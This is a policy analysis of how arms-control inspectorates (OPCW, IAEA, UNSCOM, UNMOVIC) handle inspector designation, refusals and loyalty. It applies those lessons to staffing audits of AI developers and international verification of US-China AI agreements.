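A team with perfectly balanced nationalities can still lose half its members if the inspected side refuses them. The host almost always has to have some right of refusal, because no government will knowingly admit a spy. But a government with something to hide can use the same right to keep out the inspectors most likely to find it. Arms control treaties deal with this problem through designation, in which a state accepts or refuses named inspectors before they may work on its territory.

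### Designation under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The OPCW's staff send every member state the proposed inspectors' names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience. A state can check whether any of them used to work for a foreign intelligence service or a competitor of its chemical industry. Because every state receives this information, the OPCW would also find it hard to offer one country weaker inspectors without others noticing.

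A state must acknowledge the list of inspectors immediately and then has 30 days to object in writing. If it doesn't object in that time, it accepts everyone on the list. Without this rule, a government could block inspectors indefinitely by not replying. However, the 30 days begin only when the state acknowledges the list, and the annex doesn't spell out what happens if it never does.

A state may give a reason for its objection but doesn't have to. A government that learned from a secret source that an inspector was a spy can therefore refuse that person without exposing the source. The inspector also avoids a public accusation that would be difficult to rebut. But a government can hide a bad reason just as easily. An inspector whom one state refuses can still work in other states, so a single government can't drive someone out of the profession.

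The annex also protects the host by allowing only designated inspectors to carry out inspections, so the OPCW cannot add someone unknown to the host at the last moment.

A state may object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone on the team. The notice names the inspectors, so by the time a government learns exactly who is coming, it is too late to object. Suppose officials hear on 1 March that an inspection is likely and object that day to the OPCW's best analyst. If the notice arrives on 20 March, the analyst can still come because the objection has not yet taken effect.

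A government could instead remove inspectors one at a time during quiet periods. The annex therefore requires each state to accept enough inspectors that the OPCW has people available and can rotate them. If the Director-General believes refusals are hampering the work, he must refer the matter to the 41-member Executive Council. The annex doesn't say how many inspectors are enough, or what the Council should do about a state that accepts too few.

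Two other provisions matter for AI. Within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors, a state must issue visas that allow repeated entry for at least two years. Otherwise a slow consulate could keep out an inspector the government had accepted. If a state's facility is on another state's territory, the designation procedure applies to both states. Under a similar rule for AI, both the US and Norwegian governments could object to an auditor visiting an American developer's data centre in Norway.

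### The nuclear inspectorate's rules

The IAEA's rules are older and give the inspected state more control. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s (INFCIRC/153), the Agency must obtain a state's consent to each inspector. The state has 30 days to reply, but its silence does not count as consent. It can also object at any later time, and the Agency must then propose someone else. The agreement sets no waiting period for such an objection and makes no exception for inspectors who are about to start an announced inspection. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the 35-country Board of Governors.

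The Agency tightened part of this procedure in 1997 with the model Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. Under Article 11, an inspector counts as designated unless the state rejects them within three months of being told that the Board has approved them. The state counts as having been told seven days after the Agency sends the notice by registered mail, so it can't delay the process by failing to acknowledge the notice, as it can under the chemical weapons rules. But a state can still ask the Agency to withdraw an inspector's designation at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect immediately, so the protocol helps the Agency get new inspectors accepted but does little to protect them if the state later objects.

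### Iran's refusals

Iran's safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), follows the model closely. Iran has used its right to object several times. In January 2007, weeks after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, it asked the Agency to withdraw 38 inspectors. In 2010 it rejected two more, saying their reporting on its nuclear programme was incorrect, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010).

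The most damaging refusal came on 16 September 2023, when Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, having recently removed another. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said the IAEA had lost about a third of its core group of the most experienced inspectors for Iran as a result. The inspectors Iran rejected had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment and had done essential work at its enrichment plants.

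The Agency did not publish the number or nationalities of the inspectors Iran barred. AFP's *Iran's inspector exclusion 'extreme, unjustified'* (2023) reported eight, including French and German nationals. A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) said Iran had removed every French and German member of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, spoke of three European countries, and it is unclear which was the third.

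Iran described the removals as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, and Eslami also blamed the behaviour of the inspectors' countries. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) called it "extreme and unjustified" to link an inspector's designation to statements by that inspector's government. Grossi had already conceded that the agreement formally permitted the removals, but condemned them as disproportionate and unprecedented. "Unprecedented" is hard to reconcile with the 38 inspectors of 2007, although losing so much enrichment expertise at once may well have been new.

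In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran argued that it had exercised a sovereign right, that 119 inspectors were still designated, and that it had approved eight new ones on 30 October. On those figures, the eight inspectors Iran removed were only about 6% of the list, and it had approved a new inspector for each. But a newcomer can't immediately replace someone who has spent years learning how Iran's centrifuge plants work. A limit based only on the number of refusals would not have accounted for this loss of expertise.

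The Board was slow to respond. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, it took no action in November 2023. It first called on Iran to reverse the removals in June 2024, and Eslami told Grossi that month that Iran's position would not change. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran tentatively agreed in November 2024 to consider four other experienced inspectors. A week later the Board passed a resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran then refused all four, saying that recent developments had compromised its joint efforts with the Agency. In the same month Iran did agree to more frequent and intensive inspections at its Fordow enrichment plant.

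Iran had a better argument for its next refusal. After an inspection at Fordow in May 2025, two IAEA inspectors mistakenly took pages describing the plant's interior back to Vienna. The Agency returned them within two weeks and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. In August Iran objected to both inspectors, and the Agency called the objection unjustified in its September 2025 report. A host has good reason to worry about papers leaving a sensitive site, but removing two experienced people over an error the Agency had already admitted and corrected looks excessive, and no impartial body could quickly decide whether it was.

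By then, inspections faced a much larger problem than the dispute. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the Agency inspected the Bushehr power plant in June, after further attacks from February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors returned to Bushehr in September but saw no other facilities. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council that month for broader violations of its nuclear obligations.

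In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war ended and Iran's conditions were met, according to AFP's *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026). Iran does not appear to have readmitted the inspectors it removed in 2023, but most inspections ended because of the war rather than the designation rules.

The chemical weapons rules might have helped only slightly when Iran removed inspectors in 2023. Iran would have had to wait 30 days, and it couldn't have removed anyone the inspectorate had already named for an inspection. But it could still have removed the same people eventually, and the complaint would have gone to another council of governments.

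### American grounds for refusing a chemical inspector

The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* sets out what the US president should consider before refusing a chemical weapons inspector. The president must give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that the inspector has belonged to or taken part in a group involved in terrorism, or has committed an act that would be a felony under US law. The same applies if the inspector's participation would pose a risk to the "national security or economic well-being" of the United States.

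Nationality is not on the list, but the last ground is so broad that it could cover almost anyone. For example, a president could use it to object to an inspector who used to work for a foreign competitor of an American chemical company. The president may also object for other reasons, and no court can review the decision.

The law does have two features worth copying. First, only the president can object to an inspector, so a company that dislikes one has to convince the government. Officials may sympathise with the company, but they also have to consider that other countries could refuse American inspectors in return. Second, an FBI agent accompanies inspection teams, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. The escort makes it easier to admit an inspector about whom officials have mild doubts. The law bars staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from coming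 along, presumably so that companies needn't fear a surprise check on pollution or working conditions.

### How much more an AI developer can refuse

An AI developer that hires its auditor by contract has more control over who inspects it than any of these governments, because it can choose a different auditor. Iran could reject individual inspectors, but it couldn't replace the IAEA with another agency. The table assumes a contract with no special terms on staffing.

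| | Chemical weapons rules | IAEA model agreement | Ordinary AI audit contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the inspectors? | The OPCW | The IAEA | The firm, after the developer has chosen the firm |
| What if the host says nothing? | It has accepted them after 30 days | The IAEA can't designate them | The developer can simply not sign |
| Can the host object after notice of an inspection? | No | The agreement doesn't rule it out | Yes, by withholding access |
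| Who hears about refusals? | The OPCW, and its Executive Council if they hamper the work | The IAEA, and its Board if they impede inspections | Possibly nobody outside the two companies |

The lack of publicity when a developer refuses an auditor may matter most. Iran had to put its refusals in writing, and the Agency reported them to governments and then published its reports. Before signing a contract, a developer can tell the audit firm by phone that it would prefer a different biologist. The firm wants the work, so it sends someone else, and the final report doesn't mention the request. The Illinois audit law requires the report to list everyone who worked on the audit, but not the people the developer turned away.

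A developer can also exclude an auditor without objecting to them, by taking six weeks to set up an account or applying late for an export licence. Either delay has much the same effect as a consulate never issuing an inspector's visa.

Developers need some right to object to individual auditors. An auditor may own shares in a rival, have worked for one until a month ago, or have leaked a previous client's files. The developer may notice such problems before the audit firm does, especially when they concern its own former staff.

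### A model objection rule

The following rule combines the timing of the chemical weapons procedure with a cap on refusals, which neither treaty system has. The numbers are suggestions.

1. The audit firm proposes more people than it needs and gives the developer each person's name, nationalities, field, recent employers and financial interests in AI companies.
2. The developer has 30 days from delivery to object in writing. If it doesn't, it has accepted everyone.
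3. Without giving a reason, it may refuse one person in each field and no more than three in total over two years.
4. For any further refusal, it must show a conflict of interest, a legal barrier or a specific security risk. An auditor's past findings are not a valid reason, and neither is the conduct of the auditor's government.
5. Within 30 days of accepting the pool, the developer prepares access and applies for any necessary licences for everyone in it. Those not on the first team form a reserve list.
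6. A later objection counts towards the same limits and takes effect after 30 days. Once the firm has announced an audit and named the team, the developer can't object to anyone on it.
7. An outside panel decides disputes within ten working days. The audit report states how many people the developer refused, in which fields, and whether this weakened the audit.

Suppose a firm needs a team of eight and proposes 20 people: eight who test models, and four each in biology, cybersecurity and computing hardware. If the rule only limited total refusals to three, the developer could refuse three of the four biologists. Because the rule also allows only one refusal per field, at least three biologists remain, so the firm can send two and keep one in reserve. Few firms have 20 suitable people, but a lead auditor could fill out the pool with subcontractors. If the pool had only eight people, the developer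 should probably get just one refusal without a reason.

The sixth clause needs an exception for emergencies. If the developer finds evidence during an audit that an auditor is selling its secrets, it can't reasonably wait 30 days. It could ask the panel for a suspension within 24 hours, and escort the auditor or block copying in the meantime. If the panel suspended the auditor, a reserve would take over. The panel has to decide, because otherwise the developer could remove any auditor by declaring an emergency.

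A developer can't admit an auditor against a government order, so if officials refuse the auditor a licence, the exclusion should not count towards the developer's three refusals. It should count if the auditor lacks a licence because the developer applied late.

The ban on objecting to inspectors after notice of an inspection also suits separate visits better than continuous work. METR's staff inside Anthropic, for example, don't arrive for a single inspection that could be announced. The contract for such a team could allow objections during one fixed month each year and ban them for the rest of the year.

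The panel should be smaller and faster than the IAEA's Board, whose members had many other disputes with Iran to consider. It could have one member from each side and a neutral chair, as in arbitration. It can't force a company to admit inspectors, but it could require the auditor to withhold an opinion on anything the team lacked the expertise to check. A developer that refused the team's biologists would get a report with no conclusion on biological weapons, which its customers and regulators would notice.

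### What each party gives up

The developer could no longer refuse inspectors privately, because the public would learn how often it had done so. It would also have to admit some people it dislikes, including people who have written harsh reports about it. In return, it would know months ahead who might come, which would give it time to check them and apply for licences. A developer that can choose any auditor has little reason to accept these terms voluntarily. The rule would therefore work better as a condition of accreditation, which every accredited firm would have to insist on, than as a request from one firm that wants the contract.

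The audit firm has to show the developer its auditors' nationalities and finances, and pay reserve auditors to stay available. It may also lose up to three good auditors without learning why. An unexplained refusal could harm an auditor's career, so the public report should give only the number of auditors refused and their fields, while the panel keeps the names.

The relying party has to accept a team that the developer has partly shaped. This is a small concession for a customer but could be a serious one for a rival government. If a mixed pool contained only three Chinese auditors, each in a different field, an American developer could use its free refusals to exclude all three. So when two governments have agreed to include each other's nationals, the rule should require the developer to give a reason each time it refuses one of those nationals.

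The developer's home government would keep its legal power to bar foreigners, but under this rule it would have to decide on licences for the whole pool before it knew which model the team would examine or what the team might find. Officials may well resist this, since the June 2026 directive showed how much they value being able to change the rules overnight.

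## Keeping inspectors loyal to the body that sends them

Inspectors may work for someone other than the body that sends them, even if the host has approved each one and the list is balanced by nationality. Their home governments may still pay them, recall them, or question them when they return. The United Nations had this problem with its inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s.

### UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors

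After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Its first head was a Swedish diplomat, Rolf Ekeus, and its second was an Australian, Richard Butler. Governments lent and paid for almost all of its staff, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. Under this arrangement, called secondment, the lending government remains the employer. UNSCOM also started without an approved budget, so it borrowed much of its transport and equipment.

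Borrowing inspectors from governments had advantages. UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months, and in the early years many countries lent it their best experts. From 1996 it received 0.8% of the money from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, which made it less dependent on donations, but governments still employed its inspectors.

UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites with cameras. Inspectors first collected the tapes in person, but in March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. The technicians had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi army communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons. The US government told neither Ekeus nor Butler. An American official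 said the government "did not want to rely on a multinational body" for its access.

UNSCOM's director of operations, Colonel James Moore of the US Air Force, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who had designed the relays, because the engineer disclosed so little about the work. Both were American, and their government decided which of them stayed. It eventually recalled Moore, who seems to have been trying to do UNSCOM's job.

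Gellman's account relies on anonymous officials and classified documents. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have found any antennas. But American spokespeople declined to repeat their earlier denials. The US government had also confirmed a separate operation, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about, to intercept the radio messages Iraq used when hiding weapons from inspectors. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of their mission. One senior official said that Americans at UNSCOM worked only for UNSCOM while they were there, but that the government debriefed them afterwards. Those debriefings would worry most hosts even if there were no antennas.

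These disclosures made it much less likely that UNSCOM would return to Iraq. It had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it back. The Arms Control Association wrote that the disclosures might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and Butler announced that he would not seek another term. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, and Iraq worked on banned missiles while they were away.

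### UNMOVIC's reforms and their cost

In March 1999 a United Nations panel recommended that a renovated UNSCOM have "a clear United Nations identity" and rely less on staff lent free of charge by governments. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that most of the panel's members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so the criticism did not come only from opponents of inspections. The Security Council instead replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA.

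Hans Blix's plan for UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected Iraq for banned weapons, made most of its staff UN employees (United Nations, 2000). Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, they could not seek or receive instructions from any government, and governments could not try to influence them. UNMOVIC could use experts supplied free by governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's approval. It recruited more widely than its predecessor, UNSCOM. It also trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries and bought most of its own equipment.

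The plan also restricted contact with intelligence agencies. Only Blix and one office received the intelligence that governments supplied. Staff could ask an agency to clarify its information or tell it what would be useful, but "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only".

Critics thought these reforms would make the inspectors less effective. Milhollin and Motz argued in The New York Times' *Why Iraq Will Defeat Arms Inspectors* (2002) that agencies would have little incentive to share secrets if they got nothing in return. The Congressional Research Service (2003) also warned that the new rules on intelligence and recruitment might hinder inspections. UNMOVIC had kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*, 75% of UNMOVIC's roughly 270 inspectors had never been to Iraq. One UNSCOM veteran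 said it had taken five or six visits to begin to grasp the scope of Iraq's weapons programmes.

A UN contract could not remove every national habit either. Jonathan Tucker, another former inspector, told the newspaper that French and Russian colleagues at UNSCOM tended to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt, while Americans and Britons were much more sceptical. Some of this difference may have come from loyalty to their employers, which UN employment would weaken. But some probably came from how each country had taught its experts to read the evidence, which a new employer would do little to change.

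The critics' predictions were never fairly tested. UNMOVIC had about four months in Iraq before the American-led invasion of March 2003, and investigators found no weapons of mass destruction afterwards. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* points out that governments had ignored much of what the inspectors reported. This record supports the inspectors' honesty, but it doesn't show that the lost experience was harmless, because there were no weapons for a weaker team to miss. UNMOVIC later concluded that hiring inspectors was better than borrowing them from governments. Although it was judging its own policy, the conclusion seems right, because an organisation can hire experienced people without leaving a government in charge of them.

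### How the OPCW binds its staff

The OPCW has employed its own inspectors from the start. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* forbids them to take instructions from any government and bars member states from trying to influence them. The OPCW's (2018) staff regulations require them to take an oath to this effect and to tell the Director-General promptly if a government or anyone else outside the organisation presses them to break it. They need the Director-General's permission to accept outside pay, gifts or honours. They may keep their "national sentiments" and vote at home. An oath won't stop a spy, but the duty to report gives an honest inspector a good reason to refuse when an embassy official asks for a small favour.

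The OPCW grants no permanent contracts, and its seven-year limit on service opens posts to more countries and keeps any group of inspectors from becoming entrenched. But inspectors in their sixth year will soon need another job, and their most likely employer may be their own government. The OPCW's member states acknowledged in 2023 that the policy might make it harder for the organisation to fulfil its mandate (OPCW, 2023). In March 2025 they agreed to let former staff return for one further term, normally after a three-year break and in no more than 20 posts at a time (OPCW, 2025).

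Inspectors also need protection from the host. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors in the host country have much the same immunity from arrest and prosecution as diplomats, and the host may not seize their papers or samples. Immunity for their official acts continues after they leave. Only the Director-General can waive immunity, so neither the host nor an inspector's own government can decide to put the inspector on trial.

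The OPCW's equipment rules would have helped with UNSCOM's relays. The organisation keeps inspection equipment in its own custody, calibrates it and protects it against tampering, and the host may check at the border that each item matches an approved description. The custody rule matters more than the border check because, if Gellman's account is right, Iraqi technicians handled the relays for months without noticing the antennas.

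OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years, but the treaty's ban on disclosing confidential information has no end date. The Director-General must investigate a suspected leak if the evidence is sufficient or a member state alleges one, and must discipline any staff member who broke the secrecy rules. The Director-General can also waive immunity in serious cases, allowing prosecution in a national court. The OPCW is not liable for its employees' leaks, so a chemical company whose secrets got out could not recover its losses from the organisation.

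### An AI audit with borrowed staff

Because so few people are qualified, an AI audit team may well borrow staff from accounting firms, national AI institutes or even developers. The audit body should hire them directly for the length of the audit, while their usual employer puts them on unpaid leave. The usual employer could not then recall them halfway through, as Washington recalled Moore, or base their bonuses on their findings. That employer would still control their careers afterwards, so it should agree in advance what job they will return to.

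The table suggests terms for each lender.

| Lender | Who employs them | Who holds notes and devices | Whom they may tell | Where they may work next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | The audit body; the firm has no say in their appraisal | The audit body; nothing goes into the firm's files | The audit team, but not the firm's partners or consultants | Back at the firm, but not on the developer's account during a cooling-off period |
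| National AI institute | The audit body; the government promises in writing not to instruct them | The audit body; nothing goes onto government systems | The audit team; the institute reads the same report as other authorised readers | Back at the institute, but not in work on buying or regulating that developer's models for a fixed period |
| Rival developer | The audit body, as a narrow specialist and never as lead | The audit body, on devices that stay on site | The audit team only | Back at the rival, but not on the type of system they examined for a fixed period |
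| The audited developer | The developer; they explain its systems and are not auditors | They may not keep or read the auditors' notes | Their own managers, so auditors do not discuss suspicions with them | No restriction |

Inspectors seconded from a national institute are the hardest to separate from their employer. Their government may have a legal right to their knowledge, which a private contract cannot remove, and an informal conversation with a former boss is almost impossible to detect. The audit body can limit what they could pass on by showing them only the files they need. It could also require them to report every request for information about the audit, as the OPCW requires for attempts at influence.

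A government might also have useful information for the auditors, such as evidence of a secret data centre. The audit body could copy UNMOVIC and name one person to receive such tips, while sharing nothing with the government except the report. Governments would probably share less on these terms. They might use a tip to steer the auditors towards a company they disliked, so the recipient should check each tip against other evidence and record how it affected the audit.

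When auditors work on a developer's computers, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, the developer can usually read what they store there. Developers have good security reasons to keep sensitive files on their own machines, but auditors should record their suspicions, interview plans and draft conclusions on a system that the audit body controls. If security rules forbid that, an outside custodian could hold the encryption keys to the auditors' notes.

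No contract can give a private auditor diplomatic immunity. A court can order an auditor to hand over notes, and border officers in many countries can search a laptop. Travelling without notes is the simplest precaution. The developer can also promise not to sue auditors personally over honest findings, and the audit body can promise to pay for their legal defence. If governments agreed to let each other inspect their developers, they could grant the inspectors immunity by treaty.

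### When secrecy hides a danger

Strict secrecy can also protect people who conceal a danger. Suppose an auditor discovers that thieves are copying a model that can help design a biological weapon, and the developer's managers decide to keep quiet until after a share sale. An ordinary confidentiality agreement might forbid the auditor to warn anyone.

The OPCW's rules have a similar gap. Staff may not give outsiders confidential information without authorisation, and the secrecy clauses contain no exception for an inspector who thinks the organisation itself is wrong. In 2019 two leaks raised questions about the OPCW's investigation of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. In one of them, an engineering assessment of two gas cylinders appeared on an outside group's website, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). The Daily Herald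 (2020) reported that the Director-General said the two former inspectors involved were "not whistle-blowers" but people who couldn't accept that the evidence did not support their views.

The OPCW censured both. In 2026 a tribunal ordered it to compensate one of them, Brendan Whelan, according to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026). The article rejects the claim that the ruling proves the attack was staged, and says there is abundant evidence that it was real. But an organisation that gives dissenters no outlet makes leaks more likely, even when the dissenters are mistaken. Publishing a dissent in the audit report would usually be enough for a disagreement about conclusions, but inspectors need a faster way to report an urgent danger.

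US law offers some help. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. However, a developer can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. The audit contract should therefore have its own exception, which might read:

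> Despite any duty of secrecy, an auditor may report a danger to the authority named in this contract if the auditor reasonably believes that it could kill or seriously injure many people and that the developer's independent directors have known about it for 72 hours without acting adequately. The auditor need not notify the directors or wait if doing so would make the harm more likely or allow someone to destroy evidence. The auditor may disclose only what the authority needs in order to act. Neither the developer nor the auditor's present or usual employer may punish or sue the auditor for a report made in good faith, even if it proves mistaken.

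Any member of the team could use this exception, because a lead auditor who hopes for another contract might prefer to wait. The 72 hours give the developer a chance to fix the problem or show that the auditor has misunderstood it. False alarms can be disruptive. In June 2026, a dispute over a single flaw led to a worldwide shutdown of two models within hours.

The exception could also give a spy an excuse, because a secondee from a national institute might send a developer's secrets home and call it a warning. To prevent this, the contract should name the authority that will receive any warnings before the audit starts, and that authority should not be the secondee's own employer. The auditor should also give the audit body a copy of every report to the authority within a day of making it, so that someone can check whether it disclosed more than necessary.

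For an American developer, export law and secrecy rules will usually require the authority to be American. A Chinese or French government relying on the audit would then learn of a danger only if the US government chose to share it. Governments that agree to a joint inspection could settle in advance which warnings they must pass on, and how quickly. They could limit these warnings to what another country needs to protect itself, such as the fact that someone has stolen a dangerous model, and leave out how the model works.

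## Staffing an international inspection of an AI developer

Researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors could check if governments agreed to limit AI development. They have written much less about who the inspectors would be, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone could staff such an inspection.

### Who would inspect, according to the proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. One is to send "an international inspection team" to a developer. The team would check that the developer runs only authorised code, look at how it tests its models, and interview key staff about safety and security. The paper doesn't discuss the inspectors' nationality, and it leaves the design of the agency that would employ them to future work.

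Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the US and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement. They suggest that "international inspectors" count the AI chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Governments could begin this immediately, unlike most of the other methods in the paper. In their summary of the plan, Scher and Thiergart don't specify where the inspectors would come from. This is a large gap in a plan for two rivals, because an "international" inspector could be a Swiss academic or an employee of the other side's government.

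*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about neutral sites than about neutral inspectors. It proposes a data centre in a country not strongly aligned with either side, where both sides can check the hardware and neither can take data out alone. It describes several options for who does the checking, including a third country and groups of experts whom states send to inspect one another, but doesn't choose between them.

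The most specific proposal is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Illinois audit law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC". Either inspector could withhold approval or demand changes, but they could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

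Even this wording does not quite settle nationality, because a British engineer under contract to the US government could represent the United States. The draft also puts a council in charge, with only the United States and China as initial members. The council approves surprise inspections and decides by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a looser arrangement in which the two countries keep developing AI but must declare large training runs. A "jointly governed technical secretariat" would compare the declarations with records of chip use and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. Joint control would give both governments a say in hiring, but the secretariat could still recruit from anywhere.

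### What governments have agreed so far

No government appears to have publicly proposed letting foreign inspectors into AI developers, or agreed to accept them. Neither the UK AI Security Institute's voluntary tests of American models nor the European AI Office's power to commission evaluations would let a rival government's inspectors into a developer's offices.

After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced a dialogue with the United States on AI, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September both governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The passages of the two official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American text calls AI "super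 intelligence". These passages mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a next meeting planned for November, but they do not mention inspection.

An incident channel could eventually make inspections more likely, since an unexplained incident is an obvious reason to request one. But Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time. They point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. A government that doesn't receive this information from its companies would struggle to share it with a rival.

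Neither the United States nor China has a ready-made inspectorate. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US testing agency at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no equivalent specialised body, and several ministries and agencies share the work. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a developer. If the United States accepted Chinese inspectors and wanted the same in return, China would probably have to create that role.

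### Two hundred people and a team of ten

Suppose the United States and China agree that an American developer must declare every training run above a certain size and that inspectors will check the declarations. Both governments have to believe the inspectors' findings. China would presumably accept a similar inspection of one of its own developers, but the American inspection is enough to show the staffing problem.

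The inspectors have to read training logs, compare them with the number of chips and the power those chips used, and notice if the developer has left out a run or split one into smaller runs. The team has ten members and needs five more in reserve, because people fall ill and specialists turn out to have conflicts of interest.

Suppose 200 people in the world can do this work: 120 Americans, 40 Chinese and 40 people from other countries. All the numbers in this example are invented. The first table shows what happens if the governments require a wholly neutral team, as the chemical weapons treaty does for challenge inspections.

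| Who is removed | Number removed | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0 | 200 |
| American and Chinese nationals | 160 | 40 |
| Holders of shares in any frontier developer | 10 | 30 |
| People who worked for a frontier developer in the past year | 6 | 24 |
| People who can't get a US export licence or clearance they need | 6 | 18 |
| People whom one of the two governments refuses | 6 | 12 |

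Under the last row, each government can refuse three times without giving a reason, as in the model objection rule. The developer has no refusals of its own and would have to persuade the US government to use one.

Twelve people are enough to fill the team but leave a reserve of two instead of five. This assumes that all 12 are available and that they include enough computing hardware specialists. If eight of them came from countries allied with the United States and the Chinese government didn't accept those eight as neutral, only four would remain.

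The governments could relax a different rule and allow shareholders to take part. If the next two steps removed the same proportions as before, 24 people would remain, or 18 after the six refusals. That would fill the team and the reserve, but Beijing would almost certainly object to the shareholders.

Changing the nationality rule makes far more difference. The governments could instead choose a mixed team with a neutral lead and deputy, four Americans and four Chinese, plus a reserve of one neutral, two Americans and two Chinese.

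| People left after each step | From other countries | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Without shareholders | 30 | 60 | 28 |
| Without recent employees | 24 | 45 | 20 |
| Without those the law keeps out | 18 | 45 | 16 |
| Without those a government refuses | 12 | 42 | 13 |
| Needed for the team and reserve | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Now 67 people remain for 15 places, and each group has at least twice as many as it needs. If Beijing rejected the eight neutrals from allied countries, the remaining four could still fill the three neutral places.

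The weakest figure is the 16 Chinese nationals who pass the legal step, because it assumes that the US government has promised to license Chinese inspectors and turns down only four after vetting. Without such a promise, the team might be limited to Chinese citizens with US green cards, who are not foreign persons under the export rules. If four of the 20 had green cards, the team would be two short of the six it needs. Beijing might also doubt the loyalty of people who had settled in the United States. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the licences in the agreement itself, before recruiting began.

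### Training neutral inspectors in advance

Governments could also enlarge the pool by training people from other countries in advance, as UNMOVIC did with its reserve for Iraq. University researchers would be good candidates, since few hold shares in a developer or have recently worked for one. If export law still kept out a quarter of them, training four people would fill the three missing places on the neutral team.

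More ambitious inspections would need many more people. An AAL-4 audit, the most demanding kind that Brundage and colleagues propose, uses several separately chosen teams. Two neutral teams with reserves would need 30 people, 18 more than the 12 available, so governments would have to train 24. If Beijing also ruled out US allies, even a single team would need about 15 trainees, all from countries that both sides considered neutral.

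Trainees could practise on models whose weights anyone can download. An instructor would train a model on rented chips, leave one run out of the records, and see whether the trainees found it. Trainees would also need experience inside a real developer. Brundage and colleagues want leading companies to host trial versions of the two highest levels of audit, and trainees could join these trials.

The strongest objection to neutral inspectors is that they might steal secrets, or just remember them. Someone who has seen how a frontier developer trains its models would be valuable to any country that wanted a frontier developer of its own, and to the United States and China, which already have them. Harack and colleagues point out that a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's. A neutral government might also be less able than the United States or China to protect its nationals from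 foreign intelligence services.

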